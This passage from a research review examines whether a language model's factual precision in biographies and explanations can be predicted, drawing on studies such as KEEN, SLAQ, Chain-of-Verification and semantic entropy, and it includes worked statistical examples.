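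The overlap measure is the same for all three biographies of a person, so it can distinguish between people but not between a good and a bad biography of the same person. If a forecast that ignores the person has an error of about 33 points, an error of 21 means that overlap explains roughly 60% of the variance in precision. A prompt-only score would also need just one number per person, so it could in principle do as well without requiring three generated biographies.

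A simpler approach would be to ask the model. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that asks a model, before it writes, how accurate its biography or explanation will be. Several studies come close:

- Ji and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether it was capable of responding accurately to each query. It was overconfident and nearly always said yes, and giving it examples helped only slightly.
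- *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each one. The confidence came with the claim, not before it. After manual corrections, the evidence contradicted only five of the 100 claims, which is too few to test the confidence scores well.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would behave in certain ways on a set of questions. Even when they could see the exact questions, the correlation with their actual behavior averaged only 0.24. Given a model's measured history, another model predicted its behavior better than the model itself did (0.28 compared with 0.19).

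The last result concerns behavior in general, not factual accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect a model's own forecast for a biography to be better than an outsider's.

The next table compares the tests. Only KEEN's test meets all three requirements of the question about biographies: a score from the prompt alone, many graded claims, and training on single-fact questions.

| Study | Response | What the label covers | Label | Main comparison | Trained on single-fact questions? |
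|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEN | biography | many claims, averaged | factual precision | page views, other probes | yes |
| Ji and colleagues | probably up to about 50 tokens | whole response | agreement with a reference | perplexity, asking the model | partly, among other tasks |
| Kossen and colleagues | about 15 or 100 characters | one answer | high or low semantic entropy | probes trained on correctness | yes |
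| Seo and colleagues (Explain) | explanation | whole response | right or wrong | text encoder | no, explanations |
| Ni and colleagues | worked solution or factual answer | final answer | right or wrong | score after the response | no, mathematics |
| *Code Correctness* | program | whole program | passes its tests or not | prompt length | no, programming |
| Hsu and colleagues (reads the output) | biography, up to 769 tokens | many claims, averaged | factual precision | a language model as judge | no, biographies |

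### What the prompt leaves open

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on prompt activations to predict features of a response before the model wrote it. The probes did better than chance at predicting the response's length, the number of steps in a solution, which of four animals a story would feature, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The models' own estimates of their response length were much less accurate, and those of models without instruction training were nearly unrelated to the actual length. Length matters because factual precision falls as responses get longer (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025).

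Dong and colleagues had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so the prompt determined the whole response. A perfect predictor could therefore identify every claim in advance, but it might need as much computation as the model uses to write the text. The probes recovered only broad features, and choosing among four animals is far easier than predicting thirty claims about Napoleon.

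The accuracy of long-form text depends partly on which claims the model includes, because it can leave out facts it cannot recall. Suppose it can recall six of ten facts about someone. If asked for all ten, it scores 60%. A biography that states only those six has a precision of 100%, while one that also includes guesses at the other four may score 60% again. A predictor trained on short questions learns how much the model can recall, but not how selective it will be. This selectivity may be why GPT-5.4's precision barely changed with fame in the experiment described earlier, even though it recalled many more facts about famous people.

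Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce biographies of different quality. As a rough model, suppose a biography has 30 claims, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. The standard deviation of precision between attempts is then √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30), or about 8 percentage points. Even a perfect forecast from the prompt alone would typically miss by that much. If the overall standard deviation of precision is 20 points, the highest correlation such a forecast could reach is √(1 − 8.4²/20²), or about 0.91. KEEN's correlation of 0.6 is well below that, so randomness is probably not the main source of its error.

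For more accurate models, randomness could matter more. If claims are right 97% of the time on average, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 3 points. If expected precision differs between people by only 2 points, the best possible correlation is about 0.54, because most of the difference between two biographies is due to chance.

Errors can also lead to further errors. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of starting a biography by confusing two people with the same name. If it does, half of the biography's claims are right; otherwise, 90% are. The best forecast from the prompt alone is that 86% of the claims will be right, but about nine in ten biographies will be near 90% and the rest near 50%. A predictor that also uses the first sentence could distinguish these cases.

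*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found evidence of such a change on reasoning problems. It examined hidden states early in a solution, before the model had stated an answer. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little to predictions across questions. But they could still help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, which a score computed only from the prompt cannot do.

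## The same fact asked alone and within a longer answer

A model can get a fact right when asked for it alone and wrong in a longer text, such as a biography. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs, in either direction, using SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering), a set of 3,000 facts. Each of the 16 models they tested gave about a quarter of the facts correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other. Even a perfect predictor of short-answer correctness would therefore be wrong about some of the same facts in long answers.

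### One request for five facts

SLAQ covers 600 topics from English Wikipedia, half of them popular and half obscure. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini-high read the article and wrote five short questions, their answers, and one long request for all five facts. Checking by hand, the researchers found problems in 77 of the 3,600 items. In a sample entry about the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. The long request is to discuss the Punic Wars, and it lists the same five points.

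The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. They always generated the most likely next token, so differences between the two answers come from the request, not random sampling. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with the reference. If the long answer left out a requested fact, that fact counted as wrong.

SLAQ's long answers are much shorter than a biography of thirty or more claims. SLAQ is also closer to a test of explanations than of biographies, since its topics come from fields such as algebra, astronomy, theology and software engineering, and 1,929 of the 3,000 answers are definitions, properties or other things that aren't named entities.

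Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts, including cases where the model gave two different wrong answers.

Much of this agreement comes from facts that the model got wrong both times. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measure this with a signed score, which gives a fact +1 if both answers are right, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if they differ. The average was negative for every model, from −0.01 to −0.51, and the paper calls this its most critical finding. But the score follows directly from the two accuracies. If S is the share right alone, L the share right in the long answer and b the share right both times, then the share wrong both times is 1 − S − L + b, and

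signed score = b − (1 − S − L + b) = S + L − 1

A negative score therefore means only that the two accuracies average below 50%. For the model that scored −0.01, facts it got right both times were almost as common as facts it got wrong both times.

### The limit for a perfect short-question predictor

If a predictor were perfect on short questions and its prediction for each fact were reused for the long answer, the reused prediction would be right whenever the model got the fact right in both answers or wrong in both. Its accuracy on the long answer would therefore equal the rate at which the short and long answers agree in correctness, which is 73% to 78% in SLAQ.

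As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 45% of facts right when asked about them alone and 38% right within a long answer, and that for 75% of facts the two answers are either both right or both wrong. The other 25% are right in only one format. If b is the percentage right in both, then (45 − b) + (38 − b) = 25, so b is 29. By subtraction, 16% are right only when asked alone, 9% are right only in the long answer, and 46% are wrong in both.

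| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 29% | 16% | 45% |
| Wrong alone | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Total | 38% | 62% | 100% |

Always guessing "wrong" would be correct for 62% of the facts in the long answer. The perfect short-question predictor is correct for 75%, and its AUROC on the long answer would also be about 0.75. It is more reliable when it predicts an error. Of the 55 facts that the model gets wrong when asked alone, 46 (84%) are also wrong in the long answer, but of the 45 that it gets right alone, only 29 (64%) are right in the long answer.

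How much the short answers help predict errors in the long ones depends heavily on the model. The weakest model in SLAQ has a signed score of −0.51, so its short-answer and long-answer accuracies average 24.5%. Always predicting "wrong" would be correct about 75% of the time for this model, and knowing whether each short answer was correct would add almost nothing. For the strongest model, always predicting "wrong" would be correct only about half the time, and knowing the short-answer results would add around 25 points. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take the narrow range of agreement, 73% to 78%, as a sign that this level of consistency is built into current models. But a weak model can reach the same agreement largely by getting most facts wrong, so its agreement is less impressive.

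The 75% limit applies to a yes-or-no verdict. A graded score might do better, because a fact that the model gets right in 99 of 100 attempts is probably safer in a long answer than one it gets right in 55. The limit also doesn't apply to probes that are run on the long answer itself, such as those trained on names, dates and citations, because they can use what the model wrote.

Grading errors probably make the models look less consistent than they are. Gemini's verdicts matched a person's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If these mistakes are random and independent, a model whose answers always agreed would still appear to agree with itself only about 88% of the time. More generally, if a is the true rate,

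measured agreement = 0.876a + 0.124(1 − a)

A measured 75% then corresponds to a true rate of about 83%. The correction would be smaller if the grader tended to make the same mistake about both answers, as it might when the reference answer is debatable. In the sample entry, the reference answer is that the Punic Wars lasted 43 years, which counts only the years of fighting. An answer of 118 years, from the start of the first war to the end of the last, is also defensible.

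Inconsistency affects a forecast for the whole response less than a forecast for a single fact. Using the invented figures again, suppose that a request names 30 facts, that a model's knowledge varies across topics with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that this variation carries over fully from short questions to long answers. The correlation between accuracy on facts asked alone and accuracy in the long answer would be about 0.49 for single facts but about 0.91 for whole topics, because most of the disagreements cancel out. The forecasts would be seven percentage points too high on average, which a developer could correct after grading some long answers. A predictor of short answers could therefore rank responses well by overall accuracy while missing many of the individual errors.

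### Later facts and runs of errors

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily with each successive fact requested, from 51.3% for the first to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes each successive fact harder to retrieve. A predictor that scores each question alone would miss this effect, because its score doesn't depend on where the fact will appear in the long answer.

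Differences in difficulty between the questions may explain some of the fall, though. Each question appeared in only one position, and o3-mini-high may have tended to put the most basic fact about a topic first. Accuracy on the first question was 51.3% across the 16 models, which is higher than most of them achieved on short questions. Either the first fact in a long answer is easier to recall than a fact requested alone, or the first questions were easier than the others. Shuffling the requests or breaking down the short-question results by position would show which.

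The paper attributes the runs of right and wrong answers mentioned earlier to momentum, meaning that each answer makes another of the same kind more likely. To see how far differences between topics could produce the same runs without momentum, suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each fact right on half the topics and a 20% chance on the other half, with each answer independent of the one before. The table compares this simple model with SLAQ.

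| What came just before | Accuracy on the next fact, SLAQ | Accuracy on the next fact, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| a right answer | 45% | 50% |
| three wrong answers | 24% | 24% |
| four right answers | 57% | 60% |

The simple model comes close to every figure. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly one on which the language model is usually right, so the next answer will probably be right too. SLAQ mixes popular and obscure topics, and the published figures also pool strong and weak language models, so differences of this size are plausible. The runs do occur, but they are weak evidence that one answer affects the next.

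*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* separates these explanations better, using biographies written by GPT-4o. The researchers listed each biography's claims in order and measured whether errors tended to follow errors, after subtracting the biography's error rate. This removes most of the effect of GPT-4o being more accurate about some people than others. The correlation was about 0.1 between adjacent claims and close to zero between claims further apart. Even the 0.1 may partly reflect how the text was split, since two adjacent claims can come from the same mistaken sentence.

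They also planted errors in the first sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, over everything after the first. The planted errors were mild, since 83% of the claims in the altered first sentences were still correct, compared with 97% before. A wrong birthday is unlikely to cause errors about the rest of a career, whereas confusing two people with the same name could make half the biography wrong. The test shows that small errors don't spread much, but not whether more serious ones do.

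### Comparing the two answers inside the model

If a model gets a fact right alone and wrong in a long answer, it may be retrieving the fact in different ways. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues looked for such differences in four Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They switched off one component at a time, either an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and measured how far this lowered the model's score for a token of the answer:

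importance = (score before − score after) ÷ score before

For the short and long answers separately, they then collected the most important components until these recovered at least 90% of the original score. They compared the two sets using six similarity measures, including how much the sets overlapped and whether the components ranked in the same order. Because answers have several tokens, they matched each token of one answer to the most similar tokens of the other before averaging.

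The similarity was higher when both answers were right than when only one was. For example, the overlap between the sets averaged 0.316 versus 0.272. A classifier trained on all six measures predicted which case a pair belonged to with 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 according to the paper's abstract and introduction, but 76% and 0.81 according to the section that describes the experiment. One measure alone, the ranking of attention heads, had an AUROC of 0.83.

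This classifier can't be used to predict errors in advance because it needs both answers. The researchers had to find the matching words in each pair by hand, which took 16 hours for 240 pairs. They chose the pairs so that both answers were right in half of them. They left out facts that the model got wrong both times, which is the most common result for most of these models.

The result may also have a simpler explanation. Two correct answers usually contain the same name or number, while a correct and an incorrect answer contain different ones, and different words are likely to involve different components whatever the length of the answer. Pairs in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice would help test this. If their similarity were as high as that of the correct pairs, the classifier would be detecting a change of answer more than a failure to retrieve the fact.

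### When the model chooses what to say

SLAQ's long requests specify which facts to include, so a model has to attempt each one or leave a gap that counts as an error. In an open-ended biography, it can leave out facts it can't recall.

A small calculation shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose that a model can recall a share r of the facts it might mention about a subject, and that it includes all of these. It also includes a share g of the facts it can't recall, as guesses that turn out to be wrong. Then

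factual precision = r ÷ [r + g(1 − r)]

| Share of unrecalled facts that the model guesses at (g) | Well-known subject (r = 0.6) | Obscure subject (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 93% |

Short questions measure r. The first row resembles SLAQ, where a model has to attempt everything, so precision equals r. In the last row, a 40-point gap between the subjects shrinks to 6 points. For a biography of 30 claims with 93% precision, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even a perfect predictor of r would not reliably identify the more accurate of two biographies.

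Selection also makes the remaining errors harder to find. If a model omits claims it is unsure of, the false claims that remain are mostly ones it was confident about, and a predictor that relies on the same confidence will tend to mark them as correct. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) proposes making this selection explicit. A reasoning model explores the subject, estimates how reliable each step of its reasoning is, and includes only the content it rates as reliable in the final answer. Such a method should raise precision but weaken the link between precision and the model's knowledge.

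There is some evidence that models already favor important facts. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) collected reference facts for each prompt from Wikipedia and other sources, rated their importance, and checked which ones appeared in the answers of six models. The models covered a larger share of the most important facts than of the full set. Important facts are often the ones a model has read most about, so favoring them would usually help precision too. The study's precision figures are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini's biographies scored only 13.3%, probably because the retrieved passages, which yielded about 11 reference facts per person, covered so little of what the model wrote.

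### Longer answers and less certain facts

In a longer answer, a model also has to go further beyond what it knows well. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% in the shortest versions to 96.9% in the longest.

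These are averages over the whole text, so the added material must be less accurate than the averages. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, and a longer biography is as accurate as a shorter one up to the same point, the second hundred words have a precision of about 90% (2 × 92.2 − 94.5) and the next three hundred about 89%. Most of the decline therefore comes early, and accuracy is nearly level after that. A 500-word biography would still contain almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, but a score like KEEN's is the same for both because it depends only on the name.

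The tests described above found little sign of spreading errors, one possible cause of the decline. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o becomes less accurate simply because it has already written a lot, and found that the amount of earlier text made almost no difference. They had it write about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, then add 200 words on the person's career, and graded only the career section. Precision was 92.50% after 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. It was 92.49% after about 150 words on personal life and 92.79% after 450.

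This contrasts with SLAQ's 21-point fall over five facts. Smaller models may handle long answers less well, but the GPT-4o test also controls the subject matter better, because the graded section is always about the same topic. That adds to the suspicion that SLAQ's later questions were harder.

The remaining explanation was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fall back on others. To test it, the researchers compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the results so that both arrangements covered the same topics in equal amounts. Precision was higher when the model could change topic:

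| Topics | 400 words on one topic | 200 words on each of two |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

The differences are small but go in the same direction for every pair of topics. Precision here was 82% to 88%, compared with 90% or more for biographies of 200 to 500 words in which GPT-4o chose its own content. Part of that gap probably comes from telling the model what to write about, though facts about childhood and private life may also be harder for the grader to confirm.

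The paper concludes that running out of reliable facts is the main cause of the decline. Its experiments support this only indirectly, since they don't test which facts GPT-4o can recall when asked for them alone. One of its examples doesn't quite fit this explanation. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he rose to the post in 2009, which the paper marks as false. GPT-4o had not run out of facts about the appointment, because it gave a different date in the shorter text. The error looks more like the inconsistency that SLAQ measures.

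### Stored facts that one question may miss

Google researchers have shown that a model has often stored a fact that it gets wrong in a short answer, although this report has so far treated such errors as missing knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between facts that a model has stored and facts that it can recall when asked.

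One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact like this, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of eight attempts at either task. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed the question by asking which band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact counted as recalled if the model got all four right in more than half of its attempts.

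The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly. When they could reason first, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%.

This comparison exaggerates the gap because a fact needs one success to count as stored but four to count as recalled. If a model independently had a 92% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four for only 72% of facts. But this can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 failed on 17% of its stored facts even when the questions ran in the same direction as the article, and on 26% when they ran in reverse.

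The direction in which a model recalls a fact matters for predictors trained on trivia. Many trivia questions describe something and ask for its name, while a biography starts from the name and supplies the details, so a model may get a fact wrong in a quiz and right in a biography. Wording seems to matter much less, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons.

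A long answer can also help by providing context. A model partway through a biography has a page of related text before the next fact, much like a model in Google's test for stored facts. This may explain some of the facts in SLAQ that models got right only in the long answer (9% in the invented example). The comparison is imperfect because Google's test used accurate text from the source, while a model writing a biography has only its own text to draw on.

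The same results make it unclear how well KEEN would predict errors, because its scores seem to reflect what a model has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least popular, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% from the most popular pages and 63.3% from the least popular, a gap of about 21 points. If nearly everything is stored, a score for stored knowledge will vary little and do little to predict errors. A useful predictor for such a model would have to estimate whether the model can retrieve a fact in a particular context. A method that turns a claim back into a question faces a similar difficulty, because the model may fail the question even though the claim is true.

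Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly. A predictor trained on a model's direct answers would therefore underestimate the same model's accuracy when it reasons first. Calderon and colleagues note that a model would need a way to detect when direct recall is likely to fail, so that it reasons only when necessary. A pre-generation score could do this, but a score trained on one question per fact would learn only about that form of the question.

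### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests a frontier model on the same facts alone and in a long answer, then compares the results fact by fact. UNCLE, another set of paired questions, mainly tests how models express doubt. In SLAQ, larger models were somewhat more accurate but no more consistent, though the largest had 12 billion parameters. Scale also changes the kind of error that models make. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common, reaching 40% without reasoning. If inconsistency comes mostly from unreliable recall, scale alone may not remove it.

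Newer models still struggle to recall several facts at once. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model lists. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 37%. Scores were lower when the questions also asked for details about each item, such as who received an award. Supplying the relevant Wikipedia page greatly raised every model's score, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts, not arranging them. But *ListQA* did not test each item separately, so its results don't show how much harder the facts were to recall when models had to list them together.

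Combining questions need not reduce a strong model's accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 one, five or ten questions per prompt and found average accuracies of 75.0%, 75.5% and 76.3%. Most of the tasks involved reasoning, and accuracy fell on some, including part of one that required extracting information from text. *REST* (2025) reports that several reasoning models do worse on a problem depending on its position in the prompt. Some of the weaker ones spent too much of their reasoning on the first problem and left too little for the others. This differs from failing to recall facts, so neither study predicts what would happen with SLAQ's questions.

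When a newer model can choose what to write, its error rate can be lower in long-form text than on short questions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking without web access gave 55% right answers and 40% wrong ones. The error rate for claims in its biographies, given earlier, was 3.7%. GPT-4o got 44% of the SimpleQA questions right, while more than 90% of the claims in its biographies were correct in the length experiment. SimpleQA's facts are far more obscure than most of what a biography needs to mention, so these figures don't show that writing at length improves recall. But they show that a model's error rate on hard short questions can be a very poor estimate of its error rate in open-ended text, even if short questions are useful for predicting which facts the model would get wrong if a user insisted on having them.

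## Turning each claim back into a short question

A developer who already has a predictor for short answers can apply it to a biography without retraining it. A language model splits the finished text into claims and writes a question for each one. The original model then answers those questions afresh, and its answers provide a separate score for each claim, which KEEN does not do. This method has worked better than asking a model directly whether its claims are true, but in the largest comparison it did much worse than having the model write the whole text several more times and checking which claims recur.

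### From a sentence to a set of scores

The sentence "The chemist Ilona Varga was born in Szeged and won the Kelemen Prize in 1955" makes four claims about an invented person. For each claim, the table shows a question and three answers that a model might give without seeing the sentence.

| Claim | Question | Fresh answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Szeged | In which city was the chemist Ilona Varga born? | Szeged, Szeged, Szeged | 0 |
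| She was a chemist | What was Ilona Varga's profession? | chemist, chemist, professor | 0.56 |
| She won the Kelemen Prize | Which prize did the chemist Ilona Varga win? | Kelemen Prize, Kelemen Prize, Academy Medal | 0.56 |
| She won it in 1955 | In what year did the chemist Ilona Varga win the Kelemen Prize? | 1955, 1958, 1961 | 1.04 |

The last column is the measure that Kossen and colleagues' probes predict. The original claim counts as a fourth answer, so the maximum is about 1.39. The year is the most doubtful claim. The scores of 0.56 are harder to interpret, because someone can be both a chemist and a professor, and can win two prizes.

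Other predictors, such as P(IK), can use the same questions. P(IK) estimates whether the model's new answer to a question will be right, so a high score supports the claim only if that answer agrees with the claim. If the model correctly answers "Szeged" when asked where Varga came from but wrote "Debrecen" in the biography, P(IK) would be high and the claim would still be false.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this problem with 19 scoring methods designed for short answers. Two of these learn from labeled questions and answers, and one of the two is a probe. The researchers applied the methods to claims from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini in three ways:

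- score the claim as an answer to the original request
- score the claim as an answer to a question written for it
- score a fresh answer to that question, and give the claim the worst possible score if the answer disagrees with it

The third way generally worked best and the first worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped, but the methods still did noticeably worse than on short questions, where the best had a prediction-rejection ratio of almost 0.8. Part of the third way's advantage may come from the disagreement rule, since a contradiction is evidence of an error regardless of the predictor's score. Testing that rule alone would show how much the predictors add.

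### Keeping the draft out of sight

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) popularized checking a draft with questions. In this method, a model writes a draft, plans questions that check it, answers them, and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly said Chicago when asked where she was born.

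Llama 65B showed this effect on requests such as a list of politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the people it listed belonged on the list, but it answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly. The two rates come from different tasks, since the model had to recall names from a city to write the list but was given the name in each question. A biography also starts from a name, so the gap there may be smaller.

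The questions help less if the model can see its draft while answering, because it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues used an automatic grader to compare several versions on biographies. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying the averages from that comparison.

| Version | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Correct claims | False claims |
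|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Draft visible while answering | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Draft hidden, each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft added about 3 points of precision, and the explicit comparison added nearly 8 more. The full method roughly halved the number of false claims and removed little correct content. It was less selective on the lists of people, where the best version doubled precision to 36% but reduced the number of correct names per list by about a third.

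Wording also affected precision on a harder list task, which was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question such as "Was Varga born in Szeged?" contains the claim, and the researchers' examples from ChatGPT suggest that a model tends to answer yes whether or not the claim is true.

### Semantic entropy in biographies

Chain-of-Verification produces a revised text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues instead gave each claim a graded score by measuring how much the fresh answers differ in meaning, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They first tested this measure, semantic entropy, on sentence-length answers to single questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier modeled on P(IK). The classifier did worse when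 its training questions came from a different dataset.

For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers judged false by hand. They had a model write six questions per claim, drew three answers to each, and computed semantic entropy over those answers plus the original claim. A claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions. Questions that drew mostly refusals, such as "unknown", got the maximum entropy. Resampling each sentence instead would not have worked, because the model might write about family in one attempt and profession in the next.

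These scores had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the fresh answers before asking. Since that version used the same generated questions, its lower AUROC suggests that measuring disagreement works better than asking the model to interpret it. However, P(True) had slightly higher accuracy after the most doubtful 20% of claims were removed.

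The dataset has only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so an AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09. The interval would be even wider after accounting for the fact that claims in the same biography aren't independent. The AUROC also pools claims from all 21 people, which can inflate it, as noted earlier.

Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the text that came before the claim, but not the claim itself, when it answered a question. This context helps to identify the person and to make sense of a question such as "What did she do next?" But an earlier error in the text can also influence the new answers. If the biography already mixes up two people with the same name, the new answers may be consistent with one another but about the wrong person.

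### Asking a model to judge its own claims

An approach that takes less compute is to write a question for each claim but show the model the claim's answer and ask whether it is right. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to biographies. For example, the claim "Lanny Flaherty is an American" becomes the question "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" with the proposed answer "American".

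With ChatGPT, turning a claim into a question while still showing the answer gave much the same results as asking directly whether the claim was true. The question apparently helps little if the model can see the answer, which agrees with Bakman and colleagues' finding that having the model answer afresh generally works better.

Tu and colleagues then let the model choose "None of the above" as well as "True" or "False". ChatGPT stopped endorsing many true claims, while its answers on false claims hardly changed. The researchers consider the three-option version a better test of what the model knows, but it seems worse for finding errors because it raised more false alarms without catching more mistakes.

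They report "Self-Known", the share of true claims that the model judges correct, and "Self-Unknown", the share of false claims that it judges incorrect. With the third option available, Self-Known averaged only about 50% for the strongest models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

A user would want the reverse rates: how many endorsed claims are false, and how many rejected claims are true. These also depend on how accurate the text is. Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true and the model endorses 35 of those:

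- Even if it rejects all 30 false claims, 35 of the 65 rejected claims (54%) are true.
- If it rejects 24 of the false claims, 6 of the 41 endorsed claims (15%) are false.
- If it rejects only 15 of them, 15 of the 50 endorsed claims (30%) are false.

With a Self-Known rate of 50%, then, rejection is weak evidence of an error in a mostly accurate text.

Tu and colleagues also derive a formula for factual precision, where K is Self-Known and U is Self-Unknown:

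factual precision = (1 − U) ÷ (2 − U − K)

The formula assumes that the model endorses exactly as many claims as are true. For ChatGPT, its estimates for successive parts of a biography closely matched the human grades. But the assumption can fail badly. In the second case above, where K is 0.5 and U is 0.8, the formula gives 29% when the true figure is 70%. Even when the assumption holds, the formula estimates only the overall share of true claims and doesn't help find the false ones.

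Self-judgment also works poorly when a text draws on outside sources. After Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote biographies using retrieved Wikipedia passages, it endorsed a much smaller share of its true claims. The researchers suggest that it had no prior knowledge of some of the retrieved facts. Any check that relies on the model's memory could wrongly flag accurate material it has just retrieved.

### Comparison with rewriting the whole text

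*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of turning claims back into questions. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote biographies and texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One method wrote a question for each claim and measured how well six new answers agreed. The other had the model answer the original request ten more times, then used a small language model to check whether each new text supported the claim.

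The table gives the average AUROC over the five models, using each method's best variant for each model. The researchers also scored whole sentences.

| Unit scored | Biographies, fresh questions | Biographies, new full texts | Science and geography, fresh questions | Science and geography, new full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Sentence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

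For claims, fresh questions did much worse in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and even asking the models to state their confidence worked better. For sentences, the two methods performed similarly, which suggests that much of the problem comes from turning very small claims into questions.

One of the study's examples is the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." A question about her profession can get different correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The full sentence the claim came from listed all her professions, and a question about the whole list has a single correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues used less finely divided claims, which may partly explain their better results.

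Splitting too little also causes problems. *IUQ* gives the example of a single claim that contains both a person's year and place of birth, and uses several questions per claim to cover both parts. Bakman and colleagues ran a second round of splitting for the same reason. Splitting can also change the meaning. If a biography says that Varga shared a prize with her sister, the claim "Varga won the prize" leaves out the sharing, which may be false.

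The scoring formula probably also made the fresh questions perform worse in Bouchard and colleagues' test. It compares the fresh answers with one another but not with the original claim. If the biography has "Debrecen" and all six fresh answers are "Szeged", the false claim gets a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by including the claim among the answers. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence against the version with one question per claim and no comparison with the draft, but weaker evidence against better versions.

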